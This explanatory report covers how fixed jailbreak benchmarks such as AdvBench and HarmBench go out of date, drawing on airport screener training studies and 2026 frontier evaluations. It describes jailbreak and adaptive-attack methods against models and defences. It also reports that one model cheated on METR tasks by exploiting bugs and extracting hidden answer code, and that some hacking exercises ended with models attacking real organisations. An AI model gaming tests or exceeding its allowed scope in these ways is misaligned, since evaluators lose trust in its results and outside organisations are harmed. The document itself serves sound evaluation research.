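A fixed test scores a whole model, unlike a detector, which classifies one prompt at a time. Researchers send the model a published list of harmful requests and count how many it carries out. The test misses a danger when a model that attackers can easily misuse scores well. The test becomes less useful over the years only if models or attacks change.

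### How AdvBench and HarmBench work

AdvBench, published in 2023, contains 520 short harmful requests in plain English. Researchers can send them as they are or first rewrite them as jailbreaks. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for checking whether further training has made a model less safe, scores the answers in two ways. A language model rates each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a phrase search counts the attack as a success if the answer contains nothing from a list of typical refusals. The phrase search takes little compute but is crude. It counts an answer that apologises and then gives the instructions anyway as a refusal, and an irrelevant answer as a successful attack.

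Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, set out to build a broader test with a better judge. They had GPT-4 combine the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, and used it as a guide in writing requests that would break laws or widely held norms. They removed or changed requests that many people might make for good reasons. HarmBench has 510 requests of four kinds:

- 200 are standard requests, modelled on AdvBench and a similar collection.
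- 100 ask for copyrighted text.
- 100 come with background material. One gives the model a profile of an invented voter and asks for an email persuading her that a party stuffed ballot boxes.
- 110 come with an image, such as a photograph of a lock to be picked.

The background material makes the requests harder to satisfy by other means, such as a web search. When one of the researchers used Google to look for answers to 20 AdvBench requests, half of the answers were easy to find. None of the answers to 20 HarmBench requests with background material were easy to find.

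The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that get the model to do what the attacker wanted. Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(x_i), y), summed from i = 1 to N

Here N is the number of test prompts, f(x_i) is the model's answer to prompt x_i, and the judge c gives 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. If a model gives harmful answers to 60 of 400 prompts, the attack success rate is 60/400, or 15%. A lower rate is supposed to mean a safer model.

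Most of HarmBench uses a language model, Llama 2 13B, trained further to judge responses. It counts any clear attempt at the harmful behaviour as a successful attack, even if the result is malware that doesn't run. This prevents a model from getting a better safety score just because it is incompetent. But it also means that a 5% success rate may be much more dangerous in a capable model than in a weak one.

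### How a fixed test goes out of date

Developers can train a model on the test itself or on prompts like it, either deliberately or because the prompts were in text they collected from the internet. A leaked prompt is especially damaging to a safety test because the right response is nearly always a refusal, so the model only has to recognise the prompt to pass. *GuardVal* (2025) calls the result "false safety".

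Attackers can also switch to methods the test doesn't contain, and then the model becomes easier to misuse while its score stays the same.

Suppose 30% of attackers' requests to a chatbot succeed, as do 30% of the prompts in a fixed test. The developer then trains the chatbot on the test prompts and reworded copies of them. The success rate falls to 4% on the test, but only to 24% on newly written requests of the same kind. Half of the attackers then adopt a new method that works 60% of the time. Attackers now succeed in 42% of attempts (half of 24% plus half of 60%), up from 30%, but anyone relying on the test would think the chatbot had become much safer, because the test score is still 4%.

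Developers want models to refuse harmful requests, so training on them isn't cheating in itself. The score becomes misleading only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues saw this when they trained a small model to resist the attack program GCG. GCG then succeeded against it 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most resistant model. The training helped less against attacks that worked differently, and across all the attacks in the study, the average success rate was lower against two Llama 2 models. A test using only GCG would have ranked the new model first, although it was third overall.

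HarmBench reserves 100 requests for development and 410 for testing, and forbids tuning a model or an attack on the test requests or on others with the same meaning. But the test requests are public, so a developer could break this rule without noticing by training on web pages that quote them.

Companies seldom publish their training data, so it's hard to measure how much of a good score comes from familiarity with the prompts. Comparing scores on public prompts with scores on newly written ones gives some idea. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that detectors' performance fell by as much as 57.2% on new prompts. This suggests that some detectors had been trained on the public prompts, though the new ones may also have been harder.

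There is more direct evidence that tests leave out new methods. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test only for known risks, using prompts or other triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of known risks, and two look for unforeseen risks.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat 12 recent defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most had originally reported attack success rates near zero. A near-zero rate on a fixed test is therefore poor evidence of how well a defence will withstand a determined attacker. The results don't measure how quickly a fixed test becomes outdated, because adaptive attackers bring more effort and knowledge of the defence as well as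 new attacks.

### Comparing test prompts with real conversations

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and 400 HarmBench requests with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured similarity first by shared words and then by a language model's representation of meaning. Prompts within the tests had an average similarity to each other of 0.18 on the first measure and 0.19 on the second. The average similarity between test prompts and real queries was about a third as high, at 0.057 and 0.055.

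A closer match would have been surprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use and that the tests could still resemble what attackers send. Checking this would take a large collection of real attacks, which Kaur believes isn't publicly available.

The comparison also can't show whether the tests become outdated, because the real conversations date from 2023, about when AdvBench appeared and before HarmBench did. To measure that, researchers would have to compare the same tests with real attacks from several successive years.

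Kaur describes AdvBench and HarmBench as covering a narrow and partly redundant range of prompts. But on measures of distance between whole collections, the two tests were about as far from each other as from the real conversations. That fits poorly with redundancy and suggests that the choice of test could affect which model looks safer.

Even if a test did resemble real attacks, a perfect score would prove less than it seems to. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p to each of n independent prompts, the chance that the test finds nothing is (1 − p)^n. Kaur gives these figures:

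| True rate of harmful answers | Chance that 520 prompts find none | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |

A perfect score on AdvBench is therefore good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. It lowers the odds of a 1% rate relative to a 0.5% rate by a factor of about 14, but the odds of a 0.1% rate relative to a 0.05% rate by a factor of only 1.3. A list of this size provides almost no evidence about how often a model gives a rare but catastrophic kind of answer.

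Many test prompts are also variations on a few templates, which further reduces the evidence they provide. If 520 prompts come in groups of ten, and answers within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide as much information as about 274 independent ones, by the standard correction Kaur uses.

These calculations apply only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking test prompts to real ones, a perfect score does not establish an upper limit on the rate of harm in use. If attackers switch to a new method, the calculated limit will look just as precise but no longer describe their chances of success.

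How often a model answers harmful requests in use also depends on how often people make them. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying that frequency by the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In real conversations, about 0.05% of messages fell into the first category and 5.9% into the second. That works out to about one answered request in 90,000 messages for self-harm and one in 110 for sexual content. (The paper gives a figure closer to one in 800 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) If sexual requests became twice as common, the rate for sexual content would double even though the test score stayed the same.

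### When two success rates can be compared

Companies usually decide whether a model has become safer by comparing two attack success rates. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that this makes sense if two conditions hold. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and the prompts and the judge must measure those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

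Their main example of incoherence is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B Chat. The new one had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%. For the new jailbreak, the researchers generated 392 answers to each request and judged only the one that looked most harmful. For the older one, they generated a single answer. If a model has just a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time, it has a 98% chance of giving at least one in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392). The difference between 89% and 31% therefore doesn't show that the new jailbreak was better.

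The same mistake could hide progress over time. Suppose a company reports an attack success rate of 5% in 2024, based on one answer per request, and 40% in 2026, based on the worst of 50 answers. The model would seem much less safe, even though 40% is roughly what one would expect if the chance of a harmful answer had fallen from 5% to 1% per try.

Measurement validity can fail even when both tests use the same prompts and judge. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

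E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge correctly identifies and FPR is its false alarm rate. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. Yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge identifies 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, while for the second model it identifies 90% and wrongly flags 30%.

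A judge can also go out of date, because newer models may phrase their answers in ways it never learned to assess. This can make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. A list of refusal phrases can similarly miss refusals that a new model words differently.

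Some prompts in these lists aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about political activities from one jailbreak study and found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. A high attack success rate on such prompts is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

### The case for keeping a test fixed

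Before HarmBench, researchers who developed automated attacks mostly designed their own tests. Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, which compared almost none of the same methods. Changing only the length of the answers could change success rates by up to 30%. Because researchers used different prompts, settings and judges, nobody could tell which attacks or defences were best.

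Results from a fixed test are easier for others to repeat than results from a human or automated red team. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that success rates can vary between sessions and suggest averaging several runs. Automated red teams also write different prompts for each model and may spend more computing time on some models than others.

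An old test is also useful for finding regressions, which are failures that an update has introduced. If a company retrains its chatbot to write better code and last year's attack prompts go from succeeding 3% of the time to 12%, something has gone wrong, because old attacks should still fail. A bad score on an old test is more informative than a good one, since a good score doesn't show whether the chatbot can resist newer attacks.

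Small regressions are easy to miss, though. Kaur calculated that if a model's true rate of harmful answers halved from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison on AdvBench would detect the change only 22.6% of the time, and one on HarmBench 18.7%. A rise from 0.5% to 1% would be about as hard to detect. The calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent. Comparing them prompt by prompt could help only a little, because on AdvBench the model would give about three harmful answers at the lower rate and five at the higher.

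Capability tests also lose their value when models become too good for them, but new versions of the tests make it harder to compare models from different years. If the result is 10% on a safety test in 2025 and 20% on a harder version in 2026, the change could come from the model, the test or both.

### Refreshed and hidden prompts

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, tried to make a test easy to renew while still giving every model the same prompts. Their method has four steps:

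1. Take 200 harmful requests from HarmBench.
2. Run existing attack programs to turn them into a large pool of jailbreaks.
3. Try the jailbreaks on four small models and keep the ones that work on the most models.
4. Use those prompts, unchanged, to test other models.

Researchers can add new attacks or models as they appear and rerun the process with little human work. The table gives average success rates across ten models that the researchers hadn't used to build the test.

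| Prompts | Average success rate |
| --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 18.4% |
| HarmBench requests with older jailbreak texts added | 27.4% |
| WildJailbreaks, another published collection | 63.2% |
| New jailbreaks, chosen at random from the pool | 53.1% |
| New jailbreaks, chosen for their success on the four small models | 81.8% |

HarmBench clearly missed weaknesses that the new test found, but the gap between 18.4% and 81.8% doesn't show how much HarmBench has aged. Much of the gap comes from choosing the most successful prompts, which raised the rate from 53.1% to 81.8%. WildJailbreaks, a fixed collection, also did better than the randomly chosen new prompts.

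A higher success rate doesn't always make a test better at comparing models, because models get similar scores when most prompts work on most of them. The version with the 81.8% rate reliably separated 71.1% of model pairs, slightly fewer than HarmBench's 75.6%.

To find out whether renewing the test would change how models compared, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt it without any of the earlier prompts. The two versions ranked the ten models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.82, and disagreed on the order of four of the 45 possible pairs. This answers part of the objection to changing tests, since new prompts can leave the ranking mostly unchanged. But the researchers made both versions with the same attack programs. A version built a year later with new kinds of attack might rank the models quite differently, and should if some models are more vulnerable to those attacks.

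Other tests keep some of their prompts secret. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 practice prompts for developers and 12,000 confidential ones for official scores. Only a tenth of the practice prompts are public. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a model does much worse on the reserve prompts than on those it has already been given, its developer has probably trained it too closely to the test.

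Keeping the prompts secret makes it harder to train a model on them, though a company that runs its model on its own servers could still record them during a test. Secrecy doesn't keep a test current when attackers change their methods, because hidden prompts become outdated as quickly as public ones.

Regularly adding prompts can help a test cover new attack methods. *SafeDialBench* (2025), which tests models in conversations of several messages, plans to add new attacks every year and keep a record of each version so that others can reproduce earlier results. Researchers can compare scores between versions by running an old model on the new version. Suppose model A fails 10% of the prompts in the 2025 version and 30% in the 2026 version, while a newer model, B, fails 20% in the 2026 version. B does better than A on the same prompts, even though its failure rate is higher than A's original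 10%. This comparison is possible only if A is still available in 2026, and companies often withdraw old models.

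## Airport screeners and human red-teamers

Airports test their X-ray screeners with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb from a library to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The library is much like a fixed list of attack prompts. The screener has to flag the bag and then learns whether the answer was right. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, screeners would otherwise lack this feedback because real threats are rare at work. Airports also use the answers to measure screeners' performance.

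Like AI evaluators, screeners also look for rare threats after training on known examples. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* lists searching for an unknown set of targets as one of the job's difficulties. Researchers can choose when to show a screener an unfamiliar weapon, which nobody could do with the soldiers and pilots.

### When the test pictures change

University at Buffalo's *Cognitive Studies Have Possible Implications for Aviation Security* (2005) reports that British aviation security found its screeners did steadily better while the same test pictures kept coming up, and much worse once new pictures replaced them. In the laboratory work that followed, J. David Smith, a psychologist at the university, and his colleagues asked people to search complicated pictures in which some targets recurred. Detection improved as the targets became familiar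 and dropped sharply when new targets from the same categories appeared. The pattern was the same for abstract shapes as for knives, guns and scissors.

A score based on a fixed library may therefore overstate how well a screener would detect a real weapon, which won't be in the library. Training a chatbot on public test prompts creates much the same problem, but screeners get their practice just by taking the test. The university's account recommends tests in which targets almost never repeat. According to that account, the US Transportation Security Administration has enlarged its library and plans to add new pictures periodically.

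The British observation supports the weak reading for working screeners, but it doesn't cover newcomers. The account also gives no figures, so we don't know how far detection fell. A fall all the way back to the starting level would mean the screeners had learned only the old pictures, while a smaller fall would mean they had also learned something about weapons in general. The drop may also have happened because the new pictures were harder.

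### Practice with one set of knives

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, McCarley, Kramer and colleagues (2004) measured how much skill people keep when their targets change. The 16 participants were young adults, not professional screeners. In each of five sessions, they searched 300 X-ray images of cluttered bags, 60 of which contained a knife, and learned after each answer whether they were right.

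The researchers used two sets of four knives, chosen so that knives in the same set looked more alike than knives in different sets. Each participant searched for one set in the first four sessions and for the other in the fifth. Half the participants started with one set and half with the other, so the results don't depend on one set being harder.

| Session | Knives | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Average time to find a knife |
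| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | New | 29% | 5% | 1.9 seconds |
| Fourth | Familiar | 20% | 4% | 1.1 seconds |
| Fifth | New | 24% | 4% | 1.3 seconds |

Practice cut the miss rate by nine percentage points, but the rate rose by four points with the new knives. A little more than half of the improvement therefore carried over, along with about three quarters of the gain in speed. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported, however, that the improvements did not carry over to the new knives, and that Kramer called the training relatively specific to the items used. The published figures suggest that it was only partly specific.

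Eye tracking showed that after practice, participants were no more likely to look at the knife, but when they did, they recognised it 89% of the time, up from 77%. With knives they hadn't seen before, the rate fell only to 85%. Practice had mainly made them better at recognising knives, and most of that improvement also applied to the new ones.

Beginners missed 29% of unfamiliar threats in the first session. Practised people missed 20% of familiar threats in the fourth session and 24% of unfamiliar ones in the fifth, a difference of 4 percentage points. The four-way comparison lacks beginners facing familiar threats. The strong reading would hold if the difference for beginners were larger than 4 points, meaning that beginners who had studied the knives beforehand missed fewer than 25% of them. Researchers could test this by giving beginners pictures of the four knives to learn before their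 first session.

The experiment was small, and the drop from the fourth session to the fifth amounts to two or three knives per person. The participants also had only four sessions of practice, which is too few to make them experienced screeners. The change was mild too, since they knew throughout that they were looking for knives, and the researchers warned them before the fifth session that the knives would look different, which a real attacker wouldn't do.

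### Objects that resemble the training material

Working screeners can also apply what they learn to objects they haven't studied. At two European airports, 372 screeners took the same test three times over six months. For about 20 minutes a week, 181 of them trained with a program that adapted to each person's progress and showed objects from many angles, while the others used conventional programs. Half of the prohibited objects in the test were also in the adaptive program's library, and the rest were similar in shape to objects in the library but not included in it.

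After three months, screeners who used the adaptive program had improved at one airport by 1.19 standard deviations on the library objects and by 0.92 on objects outside the training. At the second airport, the gains were 1.77 and 1.24. Roughly 70% to 77% of the improvement therefore carried over to the objects outside the training. Screeners on the conventional programs improved slightly at one airport and not at all at the other, although they were doing the job throughout those months, so work experience alone evidently did little to raise scores on this test.

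Screeners improved most at detecting homemade bombs. They were initially much worse at detecting these than guns, but after six months with the adaptive program they detected both about equally well. However, every bomb in the test had a detonator, wires, explosive, a trigger and a power source, so the finding may not apply to bombs of other designs. Screeners improved least at detecting knives, which were the hardest category by the end.

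The screeners may have recognised the untrained objects only because they looked so much like the trained ones. McCarley and colleagues used sets of objects that looked different, and less of the improvement carried over to the untrained ones, though the two studies' measures aren't strictly comparable. Similarly, jailbreak detectors coped with gradual changes in wording but missed attacks that looked completely different.

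*Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* offers the explanation that screeners store images of objects in memory during training and recognise a threat by matching what is on the screen to one of them. The less an object resembles anything in memory, the harder it should be to recognise.

People can nevertheless search for a kind of object without knowing exactly what it looks like. Yang and Zelinsky asked people to find teddy bears among other objects. Some first saw a picture of the exact bear, while others knew only that it would be a teddy bear. The second group took longer, but they still looked at the bear far sooner than chance would predict, even when they hadn't seen that bear before. By contrast, Smith and his colleagues report in *Visual search and the collapse of categorization* that people had "enormous difficulty" finding members of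 a category in complex displays.

Part of the difference may be that teddy bears look alike. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) point out that pistols also have predictable features, while homemade bombs can take almost any form and may share almost no features. If this is right, trained screeners should have little trouble with a new pistol but a great deal with a new kind of bomb.

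### Learning what is normal

Because new threats are hard to predict, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues tried teaching people to recognise safe objects rather than threats. They divided 60 people with no screening experience into three equal groups. Each person sorted 196 X-ray pictures of single objects into categories, such as knives for threats or ordinary belongings for safe items. One group saw only threats, another only safe items, and the third equal numbers of each.

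Everyone then judged 168 bags, looking at each for five seconds. Half the bags contained a threat, and none of these threats had appeared in training.

| Objects in training | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats only | 26% | 38% | 1.00 |
| Safe items only | 38% | 15% | 1.46 |
| Both | 30% | 19% | 1.45 |

The last column measures how well people told dangerous bags from safe ones, whatever their readiness to raise the alarm:

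d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of threats they caught, and F is their false alarm rate, the share of safe items they flagged. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who flags half of the dangerous bags and half of the safe ones has a d′ of zero, which is no better than guessing.

The group that studied threats missed the fewest, but only because it called so many bags dangerous. It would have stopped 380 of every 1,000 harmless bags, twice as many as the group that studied both kinds of object. Their miss rates differed by four points, too little to distinguish from chance. Training on both therefore looks better for an airport, where nearly every bag is harmless.

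Repeated objects don't seem to explain the result. Some safe items in the test had appeared in training, but the group that had studied safe items also did better on bags with at most one such item, with a d′ of 1.34 against 0.81 for the group that had studied threats. The instructions are a more serious complication, because the researchers told people who had studied threats to treat anything unfamiliar as safe, and told those who had studied safe items to treat it as dangerous. The two groups therefore differed in strategy as well as in the pictures they had studied.

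All the participants were beginners facing unfamiliar objects, so the experiment covers only one of the four cells and can't show what experience adds. It does suggest that teaching screeners what ordinary luggage looks like could partly remedy outdated training. That knowledge stays useful when attackers change their weapons, though it too can go out of date if passengers start carrying different things.

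A later experiment in the same series shows how easily the effect of harder cases could be mistaken for the effect of a changed threat. When Muhl-Richardson and colleagues made the objects in some bags overlap more, the share of threats that people caught fell from 67% to about 41%, a far bigger drop than the four points caused by unfamiliar knives. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that overlapping objects in an X-ray create a kind of transparency that people never see in ordinary life. If smugglers began to use a new weapon and fuller bags, the fuller bags might cause most of the extra misses.

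### Beginners against professionals

Comparing students with professional screeners can't separate the effect of practice at the job from that of knowing the particular threats. Experienced screeners recognise objects such as self-defence sprays and electric shock devices much better than novices, but screeners learn about these objects in training, so only the novices are unfamiliar with them.

Professionals also differ from students in ability. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* notes that many European airports test applicants for the visual skills the job requires. A professional's better score could come from training, experience or the talent that got them hired. A fairer study would compare new recruits and veterans who had all passed the same entrance test, using weapons neither group had seen.

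### What red-teamers are told to look for

Screeners have to recognise threats that other people bring, while red-teamers have to think of threats themselves. The X-ray experiments are therefore more relevant to people who read conversations that a detector has flagged than to people who try to break a model. A red-teamer with outdated knowledge tries attacks that no longer work or never looks where the new weaknesses are.

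The people who run a red-teaming exercise influence where the red-teamers look. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 relying on people and 190 on software. Some instructions asked for any bad behaviour, while others named a single risk and defined it at length. Participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals and security specialists, and exercises lasted from thirty minutes to two weeks. Comparing results from different exercises can't isolate the effect of experience, because specialists may also have had more time, a different model and different instructions.

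To isolate the effect of instructions, Feffer and colleagues used a language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as the only attacker. They took five sets of instructions written for human red-teamers and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version, and the researchers sent every prompt to all five target models. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. After the researchers discarded failed responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attempts remained.

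| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| --- | --- |
| Broad kind of harm | 18.3% |
| Narrower kind of harm | 16.1% |
| One specific harm | 17.3% |
| Short | 18.0% |
| Medium length | 14.9% |
| Long | 19.2% |
| With examples | 21.7% |
| Without examples | 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm | 15.1% |
| Without a definition | 18.7% |

Examples made the biggest difference, with about 50% more successes when the instructions included them. But the rewriting never added examples to the five original texts or removed them, so the comparison rests on five texts that also differ in other ways. The same is true of definitions. The result for length is also fragile, because long instructions did best in the raw figures but short ones did best once the researchers adjusted for the other differences.

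The evidence on how detailed instructions should be is firmer because the researchers deliberately varied the level of detail. The average effect was small, but it differed by kind of harm. For harm to autonomy, the success rate fell from 19.2% with the broadest wording to 15.3% with the most specific. For psychological harm, the most specific wording had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most specific ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered the model's refusals.

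The choice of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the researchers' statistical model, a typical difference between kinds of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical difference between target models. An attack with a 17% chance of success would rise to about 20% with the change in harm and 21% with the change in target model. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker, success rates were higher but the main patterns remained.

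Red-teamers' instructions can therefore go out of date even when their knowledge is current. Suppose an experienced team follows attackers' latest methods closely, but its employer gives it a list of harms drawn up two years ago. The team may miss newer harms because they aren't on the list. Developers will probably also have strengthened the model against the listed harms, so the team will be searching where the model is best defended. Feffer and colleagues make the related point that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that nobody was asked to look for.

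For the same reason, examples could limit what a red team discovers, since they come from attacks that somebody already knows. Feffer and colleagues counted how often attacks succeeded, not how many different weaknesses they revealed, so a red team with examples might score higher on their measure and still find fewer weaknesses.

It is unclear how far these results apply to people. A language model tends to follow the wording of its instructions closely, while an experienced red-teamer may skim them and rely on habit. Beginners might depend more on the instructions. If so, poor or outdated instructions would harm new teams most, but an experiment with a single kind of attacker can't show this. The researchers say that simulations don't replace studies with people.

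### Experience on older models

Feffer and colleagues kept the attackers' expertise fixed, so they didn't test whether veterans find more than newcomers. None of the experiments on screeners or instructions compares new and experienced AI evaluators on threats that have changed since their training. This is the central gap in this evidence, because the strong reading is a claim about that comparison.

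A direct test would need an older model that the veterans know well and a newer one that neither group has used. The newcomers would first study the older model's weaknesses, so that both groups knew them. Organisers would plant the same number of flaws in each model, with flaws of a new kind in the newer one, and give everybody the same instructions, time and tools. The share of flaws that each group missed on each model would fill the four cells. If the veterans' skill carried over only in part, as it did with the knives, their miss rate should rise on the newer model but stay below the newcomers'.

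The planted flaws would have to be equally hard to find in both models. Otherwise, a higher miss rate on the newer model could come from greater difficulty, as it did with the fuller bags. The organisers could check this by asking a separate group who had studied both sets of flaws to look for them.

Public red-teaming competitions could be a cheaper approximation if they record how often each person has taken part. Weaker competitors may drop out, as with the pilots, so researchers should follow the same people from round to round and compare their results with those of first-timers attacking the same model. Even then, returning competitors might have fresher knowledge as well as more practice.

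### Could newcomers find what veterans miss?

Perhaps veterans search where they have found weaknesses before, while newcomers try things an expert would dismiss. The screening experiments give this idea little support. Practised searchers missed 24% of the unfamiliar knives, compared with 29% when they were beginners, so practice on the old set helped them with the new one. But they had only four practice sessions, which may be too few for bad habits to form.

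The other results are at most suggestive. People who had studied only safe items were better at telling dangerous bags from harmless ones than people who had studied the old threats, but they also missed more threats, and neither group had any experience. In the experiment on instructions, broad wording did slightly better on average than more specific wording. This fits the idea that guidance can narrow a search, but the attacker was the same model each time.

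Newcomers could still be useful even if they do worse overall. Suppose organisers plant 100 flaws in a model, and veterans find 60 of them while newcomers find 30. If the veterans missed 20 of the flaws that the newcomers found, the two groups together find 80. If the veterans missed only two of them, the total is 62. Newcomers should be compared with a second team of veterans, which might find ten more flaws by searching the same places more thoroughly. In that case, adding newcomers would be better only if they found more than ten flaws that the first team had missed.

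AI companies may already have the records to check this. For each weakness, they would need to know who found it first, how long that person had been red-teaming, and how many hours newcomers and veterans had each spent on the model. They would also need to know whether managers had assigned the two groups different parts of the model, because weaknesses found by newcomers in areas that veterans never searched don't show that veterans would have missed them.

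## Frontier-model evaluations in 2026

The organisations that test frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time, are experienced, but in 2026 they had trouble with two kinds of test. A well-known measure of ability ran short of difficult tasks, and several hacking exercises ended with models attacking real organisations. Inexperience explains little of this, so the main question is whether the testers' methods had fallen behind the models.

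### A scale with too few long tasks

METR, a non-profit research group, measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Its researchers estimate how long a set of mostly software tasks would take a skilled person, then have the model attempt them. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This length is measured in a person's working time, not the model's running time, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

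METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours, h is the horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the model completes 77% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

The estimate is reliable only if there are plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than h. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. By February, METR judged that the best models could do nearly all of the larger set. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. If a model completes four of those five, its true success rate on such tasks could be from about 28% to 99%. It would therefore be hard to tell a model with a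 horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 100 hours.

With so few hard tasks, the statistical method also matters more. In March, METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Fithian re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

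### One model with three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted such attempts.

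| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The usual method, which counts cheating attempts as failures, may underrate the model, because it might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it couldn't have cheated. Counting the attempts as successes credits it with skills it didn't show. Discarding them removes all the results for several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most, which is why the estimate's upper limit is more than five years of full-time work.

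METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

METR already knew about cheating, and in January it had changed or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on. But the model cheated more often, which was enough to spoil the measurement. This resembles the earlier example of an evaluator facing a larger share of elaborate attacks, because in both cases a known behaviour became more common.

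### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR published a new version of the test on November 20. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

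Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did less well on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The new tasks can measure higher levels of performance, but they make scores harder to compare with earlier ones. People must also judge the answers to open-ended tasks, which is slower than automatic marking.

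METR's scale may also have erred in the opposite direction. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real work, because tasks that a program can mark are tidier than most jobs. Naam relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter horizons for real research work. Both criticisms can be right. A test can have too few hard tasks, which can hide a dangerous ability, and also the wrong kind of task, which produces false alarms by overstating ability.

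### Hacking exercises that reached real systems

Cybersecurity tests measure how well a model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model has to get into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The testers switch off the filters that block hacking in the public version to see what the model can do without them.

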